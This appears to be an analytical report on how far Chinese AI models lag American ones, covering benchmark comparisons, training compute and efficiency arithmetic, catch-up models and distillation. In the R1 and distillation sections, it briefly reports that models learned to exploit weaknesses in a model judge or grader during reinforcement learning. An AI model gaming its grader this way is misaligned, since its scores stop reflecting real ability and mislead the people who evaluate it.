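CAISI's first comparison, in September 2025, tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the announcement from CAISI's parent agency, NIST, reports that the best American model beat DeepSeek V3.1 on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. The announcement quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind", but it does not estimate the lag in months.

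In November, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking and found it the most capable Chinese model to date, though only a modest improvement on V3.1. It scored below Claude Opus 4, an American model released five and a half months earlier, on both hacking tests and on SWE-Bench Verified, which suggests it was roughly five and a half months or more behind on those skills. It beat Opus 4 on graduate-level science and contest mathematics, and also beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test.

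CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, included four of the same tests. The table shows the lead of the best American model tested over the best Chinese one, in percentage points.

| Test | November 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 10.5 | 7 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 7.6 | 3 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | −1.3 | 3 |
| GPQA (science) | 3.1 | 6 |

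The lead shrank on two tests and grew on two. The narrowing in software is doubtful because scores were closer to the maximum in 2026. The American model's odds of solving a SWE-Bench task barely changed relative to the Chinese model's, from 1.6 times as high in the first comparison to 1.5 times in the second. The comparisons also overstate how much the gap grew, because CAISI's November evaluation used GPT-5 and Opus 4, which were already three and five months old, while the May evaluation included the new GPT-5.5.

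The May evaluation also included a chart of each country's best models over time, based on 35 models and 16 benchmarks. CAISI fitted a straight line to each country's frontier and concluded that the American line "tends to lead" the Chinese one by about eight months. It didn't report that the gap was growing. In *US vs China frontier model Elo over time*, the blogger tomwong001 looks at a chart with matching values and concludes that the two lines have similar slopes, with the Chinese one six to nine months behind.

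By that reading, the best Chinese rating rose from about 150 with DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 to 800 with V4 Pro in April 2026, or roughly 43 points a month. V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 460 points, which would take Chinese developers almost 11 months to make up at that pace, longer than the time lag of eight months. The gap may be starting to widen, or GPT-5.5 may have been an unusually large step.

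### Time horizons

In mid-2025, METR tested four DeepSeek models and two of Alibaba's Qwen models on 131 long tasks, with eight attempts at each, and on a set of shorter tasks. It concluded that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable of working on their own as frontier models from late 2024.

Its data also show how the lag changed over time. Qwen2.5-72B, from September 2024, had a time horizon of 5.2 minutes, slightly shorter than that of the original GPT-4, which was 18 months older. DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, reached 27 minutes, between two American models that were about three and four months old. The updated R1 of May 2025 reached 31 minutes, between American models that were about six and seven months old. The best American horizon had meanwhile risen from 39 minutes with OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 to 92 minutes with o3 in April 2025.

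On this measure, the lag shrank sharply in late 2024 and grew by about three months in the first half of 2025. The evidence for the decrease is much stronger than the evidence for the growth. METR's 95% range for the May version of R1 is 13 to 64 minutes, which includes American models released from June 2024 to February 2025. METR also spent only about one working day getting good performance out of each Chinese model, less than it spent on some earlier models, so the Chinese results may be too low.

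### Votes and percentages

Stanford University's annual AI Index compares the two countries' best models by their Arena ratings, which are based on visitors' votes. The American lead fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, according to the 2025 edition. Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports that the 2026 edition put the lead at 2.7% in March 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 led ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0. An AI-generated summary of that article puts the February 2025 lead at 0.4%, probably because it compares DeepSeek-R1 with OpenAI's o1 rather than with the highest-rated American model.

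Predicted win rates are a better measure. For ratings between 1,200 and 1,500, the best American model's predicted win rate against the best Chinese one was about 65% in January 2024, 53% in February 2025 and 56% in March 2026. All of the convergence happened before March 2025, and the American lead then grew slightly. Even so, people usually cite the series as evidence of convergence, and China Daily quotes Stanford's phrase "effectively closed".

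Bloomberg Intelligence's estimates of the gap fell later. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reported that the shortfall of Chinese models averaged 10% to 15% over the year to mid-2026, then dropped to 9% in May and 6% in June. The October figure of around 3% comes from China Daily, a state newspaper, which attributes it to a Bloomberg Intelligence report on the effect of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, released in September. The China Daily article's figure for May matches the earlier coverage, but it gives the starting point as "15 percent earlier this year", the top of the earlier range, and omits the 6% for June. The 3% is probably genuine, but the decline was less steep than the article suggests.

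Among estimates of the gap in months, Artificial Analysis has reported the shortest. Its *State of AI China Q2 2025 Highlights* (2025) put the American lead at less than three months, down from more than a year. The May version of R1, the best Chinese model at the time, was six to seven months behind on METR's tasks. By July 2026, Kimi K3's lag on Artificial Analysis' index was under two months.

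The two editions of the index measured different things. The 2025 edition combined seven tests, mostly of knowledge, mathematics and short programs, while the 2026 edition gave most weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. There are good reasons to change the tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that using one set of benchmarks for all models is a mistake because every benchmark belongs to a particular era. But the fall in the measured gap from three months to under two could reflect the new tests as much as any real catching up.

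The Artificial Analysis index also differs from the ECI on late 2025. scaling01 found that Chinese developers had been gaining faster than American ones on the index since sometime between August and October of that year, but the best Chinese score on the ECI was flat during those months.

### The latest models

Kimi K3 was the closest any Chinese model came to the frontier in the summer of 2026, but OpenAI and Anthropic soon released stronger models. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports ECI scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Epoch AI had revised Kimi K3's score from a preliminary 155.5 to 157.3. That score was about five points below the leader's in July and almost nine points below GPT-6 Astra's.

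The size of the American advance again depended on the index used. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave the model 61 on Artificial Analysis' own index, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and five points below Fable 5.1. On the ECI, GPT-6 Astra scored four points higher than Sol.

Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) identifies them as the top two models on the ECI, so American models still led.

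American and Chinese models can be compared directly on GDPx, a benchmark of 206 difficult professional tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reported on November 26 that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 16.4%. Google's two best models came fifth and sixth with 10.9% and 10.1%, behind only OpenAI and Anthropic models. So no Chinese model can have scored above 10.1%, little more than half the leader's score, although Moonshot and Alibaba had both released new models that month or shortly before. Safety filters stopped the American leaders from attempting some tasks, so the gap in ability may be larger than the scores suggest.

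GDPx also casts doubt on the 3% figure. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the model behind that figure, was among the best value for money on GDPx only at the lowest prices. The benchmark is too new to show a trend, but its results don't fit with near-parity on demanding work.

EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), published on December 4, puts Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46 to 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models. That implies a top score of about 58, yet Fable 5.1 scored 66 in September. Artificial Analysis has probably revised its index, so the new gap isn't comparable with the summer's. EconoTimes also reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro took 93 days to reach the level of an American model on another new index, but it doesn't name that model, so this is weak evidence for a three-month lag.

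### The record by instrument

Some of the lags in months below are calculated from published scores and release dates.

| Instrument | Date | Models (Chinese; American) | Gap | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | May 2024 | Best Chinese model; GPT-4 | 14 | Months |
| ECI | July 2025 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking; o3 | 3.3 | Months |
| ECI | December 2025 | Qwen3-Max; o3 | 8.5 | Months |
| ECI | July 2026 | Kimi K3; GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 | Months |
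| Time horizon | September 2024 | Qwen2.5-72B; GPT-4 | 18 | Months |
| Time horizon | January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1; o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 to 4 | Months |
| Time horizon | May 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 (May); Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 | 6 to 7 | Months |
| CAISI tests | September 2025 | DeepSeek V3.1; best American model tested | Over 20 | Percent more software and hacking tasks solved |
| CAISI tests | November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking; Claude Opus 4 | At least 5.5 | Months, software and hacking only |
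| CAISI tests | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro; GPT-5 | 8 | Months |
| AI Index | January 2024 | Best of each country | 9.3 | Percent of rating |
| AI Index | February 2025 | Best of each country | 1.7 | Percent of rating |
| AI Index | March 2026 | Dola-Seed-2.0; Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.7 | Percent of rating |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | Best of each country | 6 | Percent |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | October 2026 (reported) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash; best American model | About 3 | Percent |
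| Artificial Analysis | Mid-2025 | DeepSeek-R1 (May); o3 | Under 3 | Months |
| Artificial Analysis | July 2026 | Kimi K3; Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 | 1.2 to 1.6 | Months |
| Artificial Analysis | December 2026 (reported) | Kimi K3.1 Pro; leading closed models | 11 to 12 | Index points |
| GDPx | November 2026 | Best Chinese model; GPT-6.2 Astra | At least 9.2 | Percentage points |

The ECI, the time horizon and the AI Index all show a large erosion of the American lead between early 2024 and early 2025. Since then, the lag on the ECI has varied between about three and ten months with no clear trend, and CAISI's trend lines are roughly parallel, so both are best described as steady. The lead widened somewhat on the time horizon in early 2025 and slightly on the AI Index by March 2026. Only the Bloomberg Intelligence and Artificial Analysis series show erosion continuing into 2026. Bloomberg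 Intelligence uses a scale with a ceiling and Artificial Analysis changed its tests, so the case for a steady lag since early 2025 is stronger than the case for continued erosion.

### How much trend can so few releases show?

A steady lag can seem to grow or shrink depending on when someone measures it. Suppose Chinese developers publish a new best model every four months, each matching the level American models reached four months earlier. The lag is four months on release day, grows to eight just before the next release, and averages six. Someone who measured it on a release day one year and just before a release the next year would wrongly conclude that it had doubled. Evaluators usually test models soon after release, so they tend to report the lag near its lowest. Epoch AI's average of seven months, which covers every day, is a fairer summary than the lag on the day a new model appears.

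Comparing only release days removes this distortion but leaves few data points. Suppose the measured lag on release day typically varies by two months either way, which is no more than the uncertainty in Kimi K3's score would produce. With five releases spread evenly over two years, the 95% margin of error on the trend is about four months a year. A lag shrinking by two months a year would be indistinguishable from one growing by two months a year. Twenty releases over the same period would cut the margin to about a month and a half a year if their errors were independent, but they aren't fully independent because the models are scored on many of the same tests.

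The American lead shrank enough in 2024 to stand out from this noise, but the changes since then have been too small to do so. The next change may also be hard to interpret. EconoTimes reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.5, expected in November 2026, may not arrive until 2027. Each month without a better Chinese model adds a month to the lag, even if developers are making progress.

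## How do followers match the frontier with less computing power?

Since early 2025 the best Chinese models have mostly stayed within ten months of the frontier, although their developers have much less computing power than the American leaders. This is partly because the compute needed to reach a given capability falls every year, and partly because a follower can skip much of the leader's trial and error. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models illustrate both, and the company published enough about them for outsiders to check the arithmetic.

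### What DeepSeek V3 cost

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters that uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token, so the others require no computation.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, use a rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per parameter per token. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so counting only the active parameters, its main run took

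6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3's training compute was about a thirtieth of the 10^26 FLOP that the largest runs of 2025 probably passed. A model that used all 671 billion parameters on every token would have needed 18 times as much compute as V3. The real saving is smaller, because such a model would also have been more capable. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) puts the gain from using a mixture of experts at about twofold.

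DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. The main run took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 54 days, and later stages brought the total to 2.788 million. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the total cost would be $5.576 million. Dividing the number of training operations by the chip time gives about 340 trillion operations a second per chip, which is plausible for this hardware.

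DeepSeek states that its $5.6 million figure excludes earlier research and the trial runs that tested designs, algorithms and data. The figure also covers only the cost of chip time, not salaries. It is fair to compare it with the cost of another company's final training run, but not with that company's annual budget.

Several of DeepSeek's savings came from using the chips better, which makes a run cheaper without reducing the number of operations. V3 did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take up less memory and let the chips work faster. The engineers scheduled the work so that chips exchanged data while calculating. To keep the experts about equally busy, the training program adjusted the router after each step, making it less likely to pick overloaded experts and more likely to pick underused ones.

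### How R1 reproduced step-by-step reasoning

In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1-preview, which works through a problem at length before answering, but didn't publish how it trained the model. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, about four months later, on January 20, 2025.

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains the method, which is reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. DeepSeek started with the V3 base model and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic. The model wrote 16 responses to each question. A program then checked each response, by comparing a final answer with the correct one or by running code against tests. Training made the better responses more likely and the worse ones less likely, with weights from the formula

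Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

where rᵢ is the reward for response i, and the mean and standard deviation cover all 16 responses. Suppose four responses are right and earn a reward of 1, and the other 12 earn nothing. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right response gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. A common alternative trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict rewards. DeepSeek avoided that expense by using the group's average.

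The method works only on a model that already succeeds some of the time, because if all 16 responses are wrong, there is nothing to reinforce. V3 met this condition, starting at 15.6% on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest. After 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million responses, it reached 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the score to 86.7%. During training, its responses grew longer and it began checking and revising its own work, although DeepSeek had given it no examples of how to reason.

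The output of this first version, R1-Zero, was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. DeepSeek fixed these problems with a few thousand readable examples and more training, and the finished model, R1, scored 79.8%.

The method suited a follower well because DeepSeek could use it without seeing how OpenAI's model reasoned. According to DeepSeek, the method needs only hard questions, a reliable way to check answers, and enough compute. However, V3's training data included web pages with answers that OpenAI's models had written, so V3 may have gained some knowledge from those models, a form of distillation.

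R1's approach works less well, though, on tasks that a program can't mark quickly. No simple program can mark an essay, and when DeepSeek used another model as the judge, R1 learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses over long training. Software engineering tests took so long to run that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on such tasks, and R1 barely improved on V3 there. This may help explain why later Chinese models came closer to the frontier in mathematics than on long software and hacking tasks.

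### How Moonshot built Kimi K3

Moonshot's models follow the same basic design. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a technical blog post, describes Kimi K2 as similar to V3 but with more experts. Moonshot had found that, for a fixed amount of compute, adding experts kept improving the model's predictions without increasing the number in use. Kimi K3 took this approach further.

| | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 | Kimi K3 |
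|---|---|---|---|
| Release | December 2024 | July 2025 | July 2026 |
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 1.04 trillion | 2.78 trillion |
| Parameters used per token | 37 billion | 32 billion | 104 billion |
| Experts chosen per token | 8 of 256 (3.1%) | 8 of 384 (2.1%) | 16 of 896 (1.8%) |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.5 trillion | Not disclosed |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.0 × 10^24 | Unknown |

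K3 also made two changes to how information moves through the model. In standard attention, a model compares each new token with every earlier one, which takes a lot of computation and memory for long texts. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* explains that three-quarters of K3's attention layers instead use Kimi Delta Attention, which updates a fixed-size memory as the model processes text. In an earlier experimental model, this method cut memory use by up to 75% and made output up to six times faster on inputs of a million tokens. The second change, Attention Residuals, lets each layer draw selectively on earlier layers. In Moonshot's experiments, models with this feature matched ordinary ones while using 20% less training compute.

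In its launch post on the Kimi website, Moonshot credits these changes, the sparser experts, and better training data and methods with making K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2. A company statement in Wallstreetcn's *Kimi K3开放日* (an article on the release of the weights) defines this efficiency as the intelligence obtained per unit of compute when a developer allocates the compute optimally. A 2.5-fold improvement is a gain of 150 percent, so Xinhua's figure of "250 percent" is too high.

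K3 came out a year after K2, and a 2.5-fold efficiency gain in a year is close to the industry's long-run average. K3 also uses more than three times as many parameters per token as K2. If Moonshot trained both on the same number of tokens, training K3 took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 3.3 times as much as K2, and the extra compute contributed more to K3 than the extra efficiency did.

The true figure could be much higher. Wallstreetcn's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* (a guide to K3's main training run) notes that Moonshot hasn't disclosed its chips, chip hours or token count. The article's guess is that Moonshot had resources similar to DeepSeek's, with thousands of chips equivalent to Nvidia's Hopper generation but no large supply of the newest systems.

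K3 was trained efficiently, but *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that, unlike R1, it wasn't priced as a cheap substitute for American models. Running K3 on the Artificial Analysis index cost $0.95 per task, compared with $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $2.75 for Claude Fable 5.

### How fast efficiency improves

If an algorithm reaches the same result with half the compute, it is twice as efficient. Ho and colleagues estimated the long-run pace from about 230 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They started with a scaling law, a formula that predicts how well a model will do from its size and its training data:

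L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues then assumed that each year of better algorithms had the same effect as multiplying N and D by fixed amounts, and looked for the amounts that best fit the models' results.

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% range of roughly five to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency each year (range 1.8 to 5.3). Growth in compute still improved models more than better algorithms did over that period.

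Later estimates range widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used models' combined benchmark results instead of their loss and estimated about sixfold a year. A higher figure makes sense because benchmark scores reflect improvements in post-training, which Ho and colleagues deliberately left out. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models alone improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in training compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds that published estimates differ by a factor of ten. One of these, based on falling prices for running models, is 3.2-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 6.8. Prices also reflect cheaper hardware and competition, so they are a rough guide to algorithmic progress.

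Threefold a year is a reasonable middle value, but the true rate could easily be half or double that.

### Gains that depend on scale

A single yearly rate is accurate only if better algorithms help a small training run as much as a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small models, with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, using both old and new methods. Most improvements since 2017 gave about the same modest gain at every size tested. The improvements also overlapped, so together they gave a 7.9-fold gain over an older design, rather than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate effects.

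Unlike the other changes, the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, gave a larger gain for harder targets. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extended that trend to a training run typical of notable models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and got a 352-fold gain. A better balance between model size and training data multiplied that gain by 3.7, and the remaining changes multiplied it by 2.6. The total is about 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1-fold a year, compared with the 22,000-fold that Ho and colleagues had found. For a very small run of 10^16 FLOP, the total might be only 20-fold.

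Gains of this kind favor whoever has the most compute. Measured against the LSTM, the efficiency of new models grew by about 63% a year, while the compute behind notable models grew about fourfold a year. If that relationship holds, a developer with ten times the compute gets about 2.2 times the efficiency gain. If the next big improvement works the same way, a tenfold lead in compute will have the effect of a 22-fold lead.

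*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version in which capability is

C = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help only up to the point where compute becomes the limit. Let A be 10, the leader's T be 100 and the follower's T be 10. Their capabilities are 1,000 and 100. If A rises to 50, the leader's capability rises to 5,000 and the follower's stays at 100.

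The same paper suggests another reading of the evidence. Researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because their companies were scaling up and wanted algorithms that suited this. Developers with fewer chips have a reason to look for algorithms that work well at smaller scale. Moonshot credits K3's efficiency gains to technical innovations it made while its compute was limited. That fits this idea but doesn't show that the shortage led to the innovations.

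The results of Gundlach and colleagues imply a smaller disadvantage for DeepSeek and Moonshot than for universities and small startups. DeepSeek trained V3 with about 250 times as much compute as the typical 2023 run in their calculation, a scale at which the transformer's advantage is very large. The experiments were also much smaller than the training runs of today's models. The largest estimated gains come from extrapolating a trend to about a million times the scale of the smallest runs used to fit it, and the study covers no methods from after 2023.

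### How long catching up should take

Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's training compute, and efficiency triples every year. After t years, the follower's budget achieves what would have taken 3^t times as much compute at the start. It reaches the leader's present level when 3^t = 10, so

t = ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years

If the follower's compute also triples every year, its effective compute grows ninefold a year, and it needs ln 10 / ln 9, or about 1.05 years. Other rates of efficiency progress give these times:

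| Efficiency gain per year | Follower's compute stays the same | Follower's compute triples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 37 months | 15 months |
| 3-fold | 25 months | 13 months |
| 6-fold | 15 months | 10 months |

All of these times are longer than Epoch AI's seven-month average for the Chinese lag, partly because the table gives forward-looking lags, while Epoch AI's figure is a time lag, which depends on the leader's pace. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts growth in the compute of the largest training runs at about fivefold a year. If efficiency also improves threefold a year, the leader's effective compute grows 15-fold a year and would have been a tenth of its present level about ten months ago (ln 10 / ln 15 years). With sixfold efficiency gains, the figure is eight months.

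So a follower with a tenth of the compute and equally good algorithms should be eight to ten months behind, which is close to CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro and a little longer than Epoch AI's average. The strongest releases have had shorter lags than this calculation predicts. Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind on the ECI. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, that lag corresponds to more than a third of the leader's. R1 was three to four months behind on METR's tasks, although V3's training had used only a thirtieth of the compute of the next year's largest runs.

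One likely explanation is that a company's share of the world's chips is a poor guide to the size of its training runs. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues that Chinese developers have had fewer customers to serve and so could put a larger share of their compute into training. Suppose the leader has ten times as many chips as the follower but trains its main model with 20% of them, while the follower uses 60%. The leader then has only 3.3 times as much training compute, which corresponds to a lag of about five months for the follower. This advantage shrinks as a follower gains customers. Moonshot, for example, found that demand for K3 exceeded its capacity.

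R1's timing probably helped as well. In early 2025 reasoning models were new, and the leaders hadn't had time to spend heavily on training them. A follower that moves quickly then competes against the leader's first attempt. Once the leader has put far more compute into the new method, the follower's usual disadvantage returns. METR's results fit this account, since the lag had grown to six or seven months by the time DeepSeek updated R1 in May.

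Distillation, open-weight models and theft could shorten the lag further. Training toward well-known tests could also shorten the measured lag, by making a model look closer to the frontier than it is. The catch-up arithmetic can't separate these influences, but it leaves them to explain a shortening of only a month or two on average, and perhaps four to six months in the best cases.

### Access and performance

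Better efficiency lets a developer with fewer chips do what once required many, but the leader benefits from the same improvement, so its lead may not shrink. The researchers Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown distinguish an access effect, which puts existing capabilities within reach of more developers, from a performance effect, which lets the developers with the most compute reach new ones.

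If a leader has 100 units of compute, a follower has 10, and new methods make both three times as efficient each year, they will have the equivalent of 300 and 30 after one year. After a little over two years, the follower will reach the equivalent of 100 and can build what the leader could build at the start. By then the leader will have the equivalent of 1,000, even if it has bought no more chips, so the ratio between them will still be ten to one.

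Fogelson and colleagues express this with three yearly growth factors: g_a for algorithms and data, g_h for hardware, and g_i for the leader's extra investment. If the leader and follower both start with effective compute C₀, then after t years the follower has (g_a g_h)^t C₀ and the leader has (g_i g_a g_h)^t C₀. The ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's is g_i^t, because the improvements they share cancel out.

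Index scores such as the ECI rise roughly in line with the logarithm of compute, so a leader with a constant ten-to-one advantage in compute keeps a constant lead in points. The lag in months can still shrink if algorithmic efficiency improves faster, because both sides then gain points faster and the follower needs less time to reach the leader's current score. In the earlier example, raising efficiency gains from threefold to sixfold a year cut the lag from ten months to eight.

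Whether the access effect or the performance effect matters more depends on what people use the models for. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers. One checks an AI's code every few hours and wants it to be right each time. This engineer sees less difference between a leading model and a cheaper one as both approach perfect scores. The other wants the AI to work alone for as long as possible, and keeps benefiting from the leader's extra compute. The access effect is enough for the first engineer and for an attacker who needs only a particular hacking ability. The performance effect matters more for a country trying to stay ahead of another's defenses.

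The argument assumes that leaders and followers get the same improvements. A leader that keeps a better algorithm secret gets the performance effect without helping followers, at least until someone else discovers the algorithm. Chinese developers have published many of their methods. This helps other followers, but it also helps leading American companies, which can apply the methods with more chips.

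### Why imitation costs less than discovery

The leader has to find out what works. A follower can start out knowing that a capability is possible, read published research that the leader didn't have, and avoid many of the leader's failed experiments. Suppose a leader tests ten ideas at $20 million each and one succeeds, so the discovery costs $200 million. A follower who learns which idea succeeded can reproduce it for $20 million, plus the cost of working out any missing details.

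Gundlach and colleagues give one reason the failures can use so much compute. An improvement that depends on scale may show little benefit in a small experiment, or even make a small model worse, so a developer may have to commit a lot of compute before knowing whether it works. Once the leader has released a successful model, others can make the same commitment with much less risk.

The balance between model size and training data is a good example. In 2020 researchers published a scaling law, derived partly from small models, that led developers to build models too large for the amount of data they were trained on. A 2022 paper corrected the error. Ho and colleagues calculate that the correction cut the compute needed for the largest models of the time by a factor of two to four. A developer that started later got the full reduction by reading the paper.

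Published methods can move quickly from one company to another. Kimi Delta Attention is closely related to Gated Delta Networks, which researchers introduced in late 2024, building on earlier academic work. Lambert notes that by mid-2026, Moonshot's and Alibaba's leading models used related designs. K3's remaining attention layers use a technique from DeepSeek. Raschka reports in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that K3.1 Pro replaced the attention method in those 24 layers with a newer one, also from DeepSeek. Moonshot was able to use two generations of a rival's research without having to run the failed experiments behind it.

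Imitation saves a follower little on the final training run, which costs about as much as it would for any other developer with the same algorithms. Papers also leave out details that skilled engineers have to work out. The savings shrink as the follower nears the frontier, because a developer at the frontier has nobody to copy. Imitation can therefore explain how a follower stays only a few months behind, but not how it takes the lead.

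### Does Kimi K3 show more than following?

A fast follower is a developer that reproduces a new capability soon after someone else has shown it. Lambert argues that K3 is evidence that Chinese companies "can do more than just fast following". In his view, R1 was mainly a quick response to a new idea, while K3 came from steady work on data, algorithms, architecture and training environments, the same problems that OpenAI and Anthropic work on. He thinks distillation contributed little, and that K3 cut the American lead from 6–9 months to 3–5 months. Because Chinese developers have raised far less money than their American rivals, he also thinks China is more likely to take the lead than he did before.

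Lambert makes a good case that Moonshot's work is technically original. Moonshot designed and tested new methods and used them in a model with nearly three times as many parameters as K2, which a company that could only copy would have struggled to do. But K3 still fits the definition of a fast follower, which concerns capabilities rather than methods. *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot's technical report, acknowledges that the model trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. K3 placed first in one web-design ranking, but for doing a familiar task better, not for a new kind of ability.

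The efficiency figure is also weaker evidence than it appears. A 2.5-fold gain in a year keeps pace with the estimated average, but it isn't enough to overtake a leader whose algorithms improve at the same rate and whose compute grows faster. If American developers gained threefold over the same year, Moonshot fell slightly behind in efficiency. Outsiders can't check this because the American developers don't publish comparable figures.

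The comparison of money raised has a similar weakness. American companies spend part of their capital on serving customers and on research that may fail, so their total funding overstates what it costs them to train a model. Lambert grants that American labs make large, expensive attempts at things no one has done before, while Chinese labs concentrate on catching up, which is cheaper. He adds that a developer focused on catching up might produce the stronger model, much as a student model can outperform its teacher.

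That could happen if progress over the next few years comes mainly from refining known methods. If it depends on another change as large as the move to reasoning models, Moonshot's record is a weaker guide to its chances, since neither R1 nor K3 was the first model to show a major new capability.

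## How much of the catching up comes from distillation?

Distillation may be one reason the average Chinese lag is a month or two shorter than compute and efficiency predict. Many people in Washington credit it with much more. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, describes it as the core of how six Chinese companies develop AI. There is plenty of evidence that Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, but far less evidence of how much capability they gain from it.

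### How distillation works

The stronger model is the teacher and the model in training is the student. A developer collects questions on the skill it wants the student to learn, such as fixing software bugs. It sends them to the teacher and stores the answers, along with any reasoning the teacher shows. A program can then check the answers by running code against tests or comparing final answers with known ones, and the developer discards any that fail.

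Finally, the developer trains the student to make the teacher's text more likely. For each token, the training program calculates

loss = −ln p

where p is the probability that the student gave to the token the teacher actually wrote. If the student gave it 10%, the loss is 2.3, and if it gave it 50%, the loss is 0.69. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss over all the stored answers.

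AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a small case of distillation. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. They could then reuse the examples without paying for o1 again.

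Strictly speaking, distillation means training a student model to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to every possible next token. Customers of a closed model usually see only the text it produces, so Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls the term inaccurate for training on outputs, though almost everyone uses it that way.

A model can learn very efficiently even from a teacher's plain text. R1's reinforcement learning made 16 attempts at each problem, so a model that solves a hard problem once in a thousand attempts would get all 16 wrong 98% of the time and learn nothing from them. A single correct solution from a teacher gives the model hundreds or thousands of tokens to imitate.

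In another variant, the student writes its own answers and the teacher only scores them against a list of criteria. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely. This extends R1's method to essays and other work that a simple program can't mark. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek used Claude as a grader. The student may learn to exploit the grader, as R1 did.

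### What a student can learn, and whether it can pass its teacher

DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller Qwen models, and Epoch AI compares their scores with R1's.

| Model | Parameters in use | AIME (contest mathematics) | MATH (easier mathematics) | GPQA (graduate science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
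| Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
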